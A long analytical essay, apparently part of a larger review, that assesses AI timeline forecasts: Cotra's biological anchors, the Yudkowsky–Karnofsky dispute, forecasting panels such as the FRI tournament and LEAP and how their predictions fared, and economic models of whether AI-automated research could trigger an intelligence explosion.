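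| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Computation used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the rough calculation gives 2031 instead of 2041. Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model and got 2030.

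Cotra had relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown about image recognition. They found that the computation needed to match a leading system from 2012 had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but nobody could yet train transformative AI and measure the result. Later research suggested that algorithms instead improve faster on difficult tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy gains. Even Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted figure, about 68% a year, was far below the measured 200%. Cotra's caution therefore caused only about a third of this error, and the rest came from relying on that paper.

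A blogger called nostalgebraist had noticed in advance that the whole algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, although his main complaint was about hardware trends. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for some of the most important rates, where ranges would have widened the final distribution. Alexander thinks ranges might also have given more probability to very early dates. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median he considered current in 2026.

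Alexander takes the episode as good news for forecasting, because correcting one or two inputs would have given a forecast in 2020 that still looked reasonable six years later. But looking reasonable doesn't confirm the forecast's final date. Transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, had not arrived, and agreement with other people's forecasts doesn't show that any of them is right. The inputs are a better argument for her method, because other people could check the claims it used about spending, prices and algorithms within five years, and they found out exactly which one was wrong.

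### "The trick that never works"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought that no choice of inputs could make the method work. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) gives his reasons in a series of imaginary conversations, the first with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

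Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed to produce intelligence, but engineers using other methods might need far more or far less.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute.

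Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date because Cotra's median was exactly thirty years after her report. Platt's law, a half-joking rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, holds that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky thought a model with enough adjustable inputs could produce whatever date sounded reasonable, and he singled out the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the input with the largest error. But nobody has shown that Cotra chose that rate to reach 2050, and she had explained her reasons for it.

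Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (December 2021). He pointed out that Cotra had never assumed that the methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI. She reasoned that once one expensive method becomes affordable, somebody will probably use it or a cheaper one. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but still found the method useful because it gave rough limits on the date of transformative AI.

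This is a good reply to the comparison with energy. If training a brain-sized network would work, its cost limits how long people would have to wait, whether or not the network resembles a brain. The disagreement is then whether it would work. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably work.

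The evidence since then has favoured Karnofsky on this point. Alexander reported in February 2026 that AI had kept improving predictably with more computation and that nothing had replaced deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But Yudkowsky was apparently right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed early or, given thirty years, somebody would find something better, and the first seems to be happening.

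Yudkowsky acknowledged in the dialogue that his argument had a weakness, since biology can't show that Cotra's date was too late if it tells us nothing about the date. He revised his position to claim, separately, that the biological calculation is nearly worthless and that his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on that calculation, implies shorter timelines.

Karnofsky treated Cotra's median of 2050 as a soft upper limit, which would suggest expecting transformative AI earlier, but his own median was about 2060. He explained that he and Cotra both tended to move their dates later because they felt that anyone predicting something so dramatic had the burden of proof. Cotra recommended reading the model's output as "a rough central estimate". Readers were left with both interpretations, and someone who reads 2050 as an upper limit will prepare much sooner than someone who reads it as the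 middle of the range.

Karnofsky had a better answer to Platt's law. He argued that past forecasts don't follow the thirty-year rule very closely, and that readers of Cotra's report had reached medians ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40. He also noted that Moravec's 1988 forecast, which allowed for errors that would move the date to 2020, will have been impressively close if transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2040.

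### Narayanan and Kapoor on numbers in policy

Yudkowsky objected to one method of producing a number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected more generally in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Much of their reasoning also applies to timelines.

They considered where a trustworthy probability could come from. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar drivers, but there is no reference class, or set of similar past cases, for machines that match or surpass people. Physicists can calculate some risks from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop. The remaining source is personal judgement, which people can trust if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. But a good record on elections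 or wars is little evidence that someone can forecast an event that has never happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that expressing an expert's hunch as a percentage doesn't make it such a reason. They preferred policies that would be useful over a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

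Earlier attempts to forecast AI support much of this. Davidson used a reference class of other ambitious technologies, but his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 still ranged from 5% to 35%. Cotra used a theory, but the dispute with Yudkowsky shows that it was far from settled. Under her three sets of assumptions, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%, so adding a decimal place to any of those figures would have been meaningless.

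One reply is that a decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if transformative AI arrives by 2036, but would otherwise be useless. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of arrival by then is above 5%. A government that weighs costs against benefits and decides not to spend is acting as if the chance were lower.

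The reply is correct, but the decision implies only that the chance is above or below 5%, not that anyone can tell 18% from 25% or that officials should quote either figure. Officials can also sometimes avoid the calculation by doing what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and choosing measures such as better computer security, which is worth having even if transformative AI is a century away. They can't avoid it for measures that are expensive and useful only if transformative AI arrives soon.

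Alexander adds that uncertainty doesn't favour inaction. Many of Cotra's critics argued that her model could be wrong and concluded that there was no need to worry. But its dates could also be too late, as now seems likely.

The other reply is that people can score forecasts of nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor had few objections to such forecasts, and forecasters can build a track record by checking their predictions against the next few years' spending or benchmark results. That record helps timelines more than estimates of extinction. If effective compute grows three times as fast as a forecaster expected, the forecaster should move the date by an amount that anyone can calculate. There is no comparable short-run measurement for calculating how far to revise the chance that AI kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore considerably stronger against the extinction probabilities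 they were attacking than against timelines.

### A range in place of a single probability

Some philosophers take a middle position called imprecise probability. They hold that when evidence is poor, a reasonable person can have a range of credences, or degrees of belief, instead of a single one. Someone persuaded by Cotra's alternatives might say that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is between 2% and 45% and decline to name a best guess within that range.

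This differs from having a broad distribution over dates. Ord's 80% interval for his own date is 97 years wide, but it comes from one curve that gives each year a single probability, whereas an imprecise forecaster has many curves. The difference matters because broadening a curve around a bad estimate leaves that estimate in place. Yudkowsky complained that people who learned of an error in a biological forecast would widen their intervals but keep the same median.

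The range is more honest about weak evidence, but it makes some decisions harder. At 2%, the government's $1 billion of preparations would prevent $0.4 billion of damage on average, so they would be a waste. At 45% they would prevent $9 billion. The range gives no verdict, and the government needs another rule:

- It can act only when every probability in the range favours acting. It would then do nothing here, and would rarely prepare for anything uncertain.
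- It can judge each option by its worst result within the range. It would then prepare, because doing nothing could mean an expected loss of $9 billion, but it might also spend heavily on many dangers that are very unlikely.
- It can choose a point within the range, such as the middle. It would then prepare, but it would be using a single probability after all.

The philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2010 that imprecise probabilities can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed gain. One bet pays $15 if transformative AI arrives by 2050 and loses $10 if it doesn't. A second bet pays $15 if it doesn't arrive by then and loses $10 if it does. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. A person with a single probability will always want at least one bet, since the first is favourable above 40% and the second below 60%. Someone whose probability is a range from 20% to 80% can't say that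 either bet is favourable, and may refuse each in turn.

Defenders reply that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming would consider them together. That reply works when people can see their choices in advance, but a government usually decides on one budget or law at a time.

New evidence can also widen the range. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability that transformative AI is near at between 1% and 50%, and then something happens that is ten times as likely if it is near as if it is not. Updating each end gives a new range of about 9% to 91%. Every probability in the range has risen, but the range now spans 82 percentage points instead of 49.

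A reasonable compromise for published forecasts is to give a best guess and the range that other defensible assumptions produce, as Cotra did. A reader who has to make a decision can use the best guess, then check whether other values in the range would change the decision. In the example, the government should prepare under Cotra's best guess and her aggressive assumptions, but not under her conservative ones.

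### Did Open Philanthropy's hedged timelines mislead people?

Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that caveats could make matters worse. He thought that a long, careful report with many alternative calculations would probably lead readers to give the exercise more authority, when the uncertainties should have persuaded them to discard it. Karnofsky's reply gives this worry some support. Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote that the method had influenced his own timelines more than anything except trust in other people's views, even though the draft report did not represent the institution's view.

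In 2025 Yudkowsky made a broader accusation and invited people to contradict it. He believed that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had set their timelines too long and the chance of catastrophe too low. He argued that these beliefs had controlled funding and that their supporters had publicly promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

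People who knew the organisation well disputed this, saying that many of its staff had expected transformative AI within thirty years and had put the risk of disaster above 10%. Staff had also directed much of the safety funding towards early and dangerous scenarios, where they thought they could do more good. An engineer who worked on Davidson's 2023 model recalled that its basic argument was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT made short timelines respectable.

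These answers are a better defence of the grants than of the public forecasts. If many staff expected AI much earlier than 2050, outsiders who relied on the published median didn't know it. One person also remembered a private talk in 2018 at which advisers close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was worth building without convincing them that it was dangerous. If that one recollection is accurate, some of the best-informed people deliberately kept their short timelines out of the public debate.

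Other critics asked whether Yudkowsky's own forecasts were any better. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and a December 2022 tweet of his seemed to imply a median of about 2028. One critic argued that if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after about 2037, Cotra's explicit forecast will have been closer than Yudkowsky's implied one. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying something wrong, and that he had called her timelines too long only because others insisted that he say whether they were too long or too short.

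Nobody in the argument identified a grant that Open Philanthropy would have made differently with a median of 2035, so the charge that the forecast misdirected its money remains unproved. Cotra's whole distribution gave readers fair warning, with nearly a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by 2036, but those who remembered only "2050" missed it. Open Philanthropy told readers that the draft was not the institution's view, which left them to guess what its staff believed. It could have helped them by publishing staff members' medians beside Cotra's.

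## Forecasting panels and their record

Narayanan and Kapoor distrusted probabilities for unprecedented events, but had few objections to forecasts that people can soon check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, has asked the same participants for both kinds of forecast. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Narayanan co-wrote LEAP's first report.

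### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of whom worked on dangers such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Over four months they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar answers, but they didn't converge, as Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Hadshar, who analysed the AI forecasts with the institute, found that the groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

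Many questions had answers that anyone could look up later, such as the best score on a named benchmark. AGI has no such measure, so the institute asked participants for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, acting as judge, would affirm by a certain year that AGI existed. The group figures are medians.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
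| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Naming a judge avoids an argument over where Ord's cloud begins, but the forecast then also depends on what the judge will say. Someone who gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2030, and a 75% chance that Bostrom would say so by then if it did, should have answered 9%. Bostrom would turn 127 in 2100, so the figures for that year make sense only as forecasts about AGI itself. The experts' 9% is also the median of only five people's answers.

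A second question used four tests instead of a judge. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046.

After the tournament, the institute asked about AGI again, defining it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although they had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. AI experts went from 46% by 2050 to 20% by 2070, but only 23 of them answered the later question. Participants may have thought less carefully in the follow-up because they weren't paid for accuracy, or they may have expected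 Bostrom to accept as AGI something that could not fully replace workers.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

### How LEAP works

LEAP surveys its members every month so that the institute can see how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

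Each question comes with background data and the rule for deciding the outcome. Payment depends partly on accuracy, under a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. For most quantities, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The institute publishes the median of the experts' medians. When each person divides 100% among several scenarios, it publishes averages instead, because the medians might not add up to 100%.

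People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered, but 14% of those the institute originally set out to survey. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the original list. The institute weights the answers to correct for such differences and says this barely changes the results.

Asking experts for a range as well as a median also shows how much they disagree, which AI Impacts' combined curve hid. About half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

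### The dispute over 23%

LEAP's first survey described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030, from a slow scenario in which AI is a capable assistant to a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' answers averaged 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% figure as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

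But the institute had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability, even though both are percentages. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. In the same way, an expert's answer to the LEAP question depends on how likely rapid progress is and on how the panel would vote in each case. If q is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share who would then choose "rapid", and b is the share who would choose it anyway, the expected share is qa + (1 − q)b. Two experts with very different opinions could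 both answer 23%:

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The best answer also depended on the scoring rule. The institute used squared error, which rewards forecasting the expected share. If it had used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the best answer would have been the median outcome, 15% for the expert in the top row and 5% for the other. As titotal argued, hardly anyone would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

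The institute corrected its text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the questionnaire but may not match what panellists meant. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. Readers can't tell from the answers which question panellists had in mind, but if most gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original wording was closer to their opinions than the correction is.

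The institute had good reason to ask about votes, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score everyone's predictions. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that even someone who would stubbornly choose "rapid" whatever happened could usefully predict what colleagues would say. He also thought the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal agreed that it didn't discredit the rest of the report, but pointed out that this was one of only a few questions, out of 18, about AI progress in general. That made it the one people were most likely to quote.

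titotal suggested asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario, then adding a question about the panel's votes that the institute could score. This would have taken only a little more of panellists' time, and it would have prevented the confusion.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious. It included robots in some homes that could load a dishwasher, while the median forecast on Metaculus put a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Someone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. But if the lowest option on a list already assumes a lot, respondents may treat that much progress as guaranteed.

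### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

LEAP asked about AGI again in April and May 2026, with a clearer question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed.

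The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047, though in 2022 they had been much more sceptical than the experts.

The institute's heading leaves out the condition, stating only that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two questions. A footnote adds to the confusion by describing AGI as outperforming the best humans, a harder test than the 90th percentile.

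The AGI question asks for a real probability, but the panel could still be wrong about whether AGI exists. In one of titotal's examples, someone gives an event a 23% chance. The panel has a 90% chance of announcing the event if it happens and a 20% chance of announcing it if it doesn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

Some newer questions ask panellists to assume a level of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert forecast that advanced economies would grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Under the same assumption, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

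Even when told to assume that machines match the best people by 2030, most of these experts didn't expect growth two decades later to be close to 20–30% a year, Cotra's threshold for transformative AI. Slow adoption may explain part of the difference, since her threshold assumes that AI is widely used.

The panel also thought rapid progress would be more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, because each depends on a different pace of progress.

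### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters did so more badly. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9% | 21% |
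| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2% | 9% |

Some of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, rather than from a better understanding of AI. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, where the optimists were wrong. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

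Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. But individuals did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Expecting little change worked well on most of the tournament's questions but poorly on those about AI.

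A different group did much better at forecasting benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most came to the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of its organiser, AI Digest. Many were early in their careers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
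| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

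Some of these forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which partly explains the error on Cybench. Revenue was a bigger surprise. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

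LEAP's forecasters expected slower progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
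| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by end of 2030. Todd: 97% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI | Most panellists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

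The time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of software task that AI completes at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long human experts need for the task. The surveyed experts made their forecast of 3.4 hours in April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. METR published the figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The error about work may come from the baseline LEAP gave panellists. It had told them that AI assisted 2% of working hours in late 2024, but a revised estimate put the figure at around 4.1%, within a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Panellists who forecast 4% were therefore expecting the share to double. If the revised estimate is right, the share grew by only about 40%, so they overestimated the growth even though their forecast was too low.

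Todd says he forecast progress that was too slow partly because he assumed AI progress would fall back towards its pace before 2024. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. With steady progress, if scores rise from 2% to 4% in a given period, they may later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, instead of from 10% to 12%.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd judges that they were right. So they could underestimate AI's abilities and the revenue of the companies selling it, yet correctly expect little change in most of the economy. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue in 2026 may turn out too high.

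Todd thinks company leaders were the main group who expected too much, though only slightly. Anyone who heard that something would happen in six months and assumed six to eighteen would have done well. That advice is hard to extend to longer forecasts. Something promised in two years could take six if delays grow in proportion, but three at most if they never exceed a year.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Three of the four came from company leaders. Both verdicts could be fair, because the site chooses the most prominent predictions and fails any that miss their deadline, while Todd's rule allows a delay of up to a year.

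### What these errors imply about human-level AI

Forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress on many questions, but these errors are not independent evidence, because the outcomes share causes. Epoch AI found that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. One unexpectedly good training method could make a forecaster wrong about all five benchmarks.

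The tournament's four AI results would be stronger evidence against the forecasters if the results were independent. In that case, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If a single cause drove all four, so that the least likely result guaranteed the others, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The experts' corresponding figures are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. Even with a single cause, the results count against the superforecasters, but they amount to only one bad miss.

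A faster pace should still move most people's dates earlier. Suppose an expert in 2026 expects AGI in 2050, then learns that AI is improving twice as fast as the forecast assumed. If the whole 24-year wait depends on that pace, it halves, and the new date is 2038. If half the wait comes from obstacles unaffected by the pace, such as unreliability over long projects, the date moves only to 2044. The expert should also adjust only for information the forecast didn't already include. LEAP's panellists knew about the progress of 2025 when they gave their median of 2050, but not about the FrontierMath score of September 2026.

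Benchmarks can't show how much such obstacles will delay human-level AI. RE-Bench, for example, uses tidy research problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in its tournament between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and how dangerous they thought the coming century would be.

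## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Being good at forecasting next year's benchmarks helps little in judging what would happen once AI systems did AI research themselves. Chalmers assumed that every gain in intelligence would bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on semi-informative priors, and his colleagues at Forethought have since worked to replace that assumption with quantities that people can estimate from data. Their forecast is conditional on AI fully automating AI research, and gives a probability that progress will then speed up, and by how much.

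### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and other techniques that don't require new chips. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

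| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training new models (about three months) | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC | Refitting factories and making enough of the new chips (many months) | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
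| Chip production | Mining, construction and manufacturing | Building factories (years) | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

Room to grow is measured in effective compute, and all the figures are very rough. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for the full stack. If the three loops were independent, the last two probabilities would be at least 82% and 96%, so they must think that whatever makes one loop too weak would probably weaken the others.

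They expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data on their own work. If the software loop proved too weak, an explosion could still come through chips, but it would start slowly and involve many more companies and countries. They also describe a bumpy scenario, in which a software explosion fades after about a thousandfold improvement and a slower industrial one comes later.

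These probabilities assume that AI has already taken over the work in question and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. Davidson and colleagues say the overall chance is lower, but they don't say by how much.

They also decline to say how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion, and other researchers use the term differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean an acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time, which is useful in an equation but can't happen in reality. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different probabilities of an intelligence explosion, such as 60% and zero.

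### The threshold

The software case rests on a standard economic model of innovation, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a given set of chips, and let E be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of S is proportional to

E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when effort increases. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

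While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so E is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next by 2^(β−λ).

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort. If r equals 1, software grows at a constant exponential rate. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

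Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month:

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 107% |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | half a month | two months |
| Time for twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement | 11 months | 42 months |

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 months, though real software would reach some limit first. If r is 0.8, infinitely many doublings would not fit into any finite period, and progress slows.

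Two researchers who disagree only about whether λ is 0.4 or 0.6 therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether an explosion would happen. Early evidence might not show which of them is right, because the third doubling would take 26 days in one case and 35 in the other, and a delayed training run could easily hide that difference.

### Estimates of r

One simple way to estimate r uses historical growth rates. If software has improved at a constant rate, growing research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

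The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much their changes improve it and record the tests they run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a normal curve, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

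Epoch AI's median estimates of r for four other kinds of software, including image recognition, were all above 1. But Epoch had only one average rate of improvement for each kind, and none of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from 1. For the whole American economy, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32.

None of these estimates measures quite what the software loop requires. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start with Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

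| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run add to the gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get easy gains from moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
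| Other easy gains will have run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the threshold, and any of the five adjustments could move it to the other side. For example, the second row doubles the estimate. That factor is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5.

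Davidson and Houlden allow for such errors by giving r a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so r is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This gives r a 58% chance of being above 1, which they round to 60%.

Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill published new estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central figures for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, again with wide margins of error. They measured research effort by counting published papers, and warned that this misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for instance, depend on a technique inspired by image recognition research.

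Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, worked out what such values would mean. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half.

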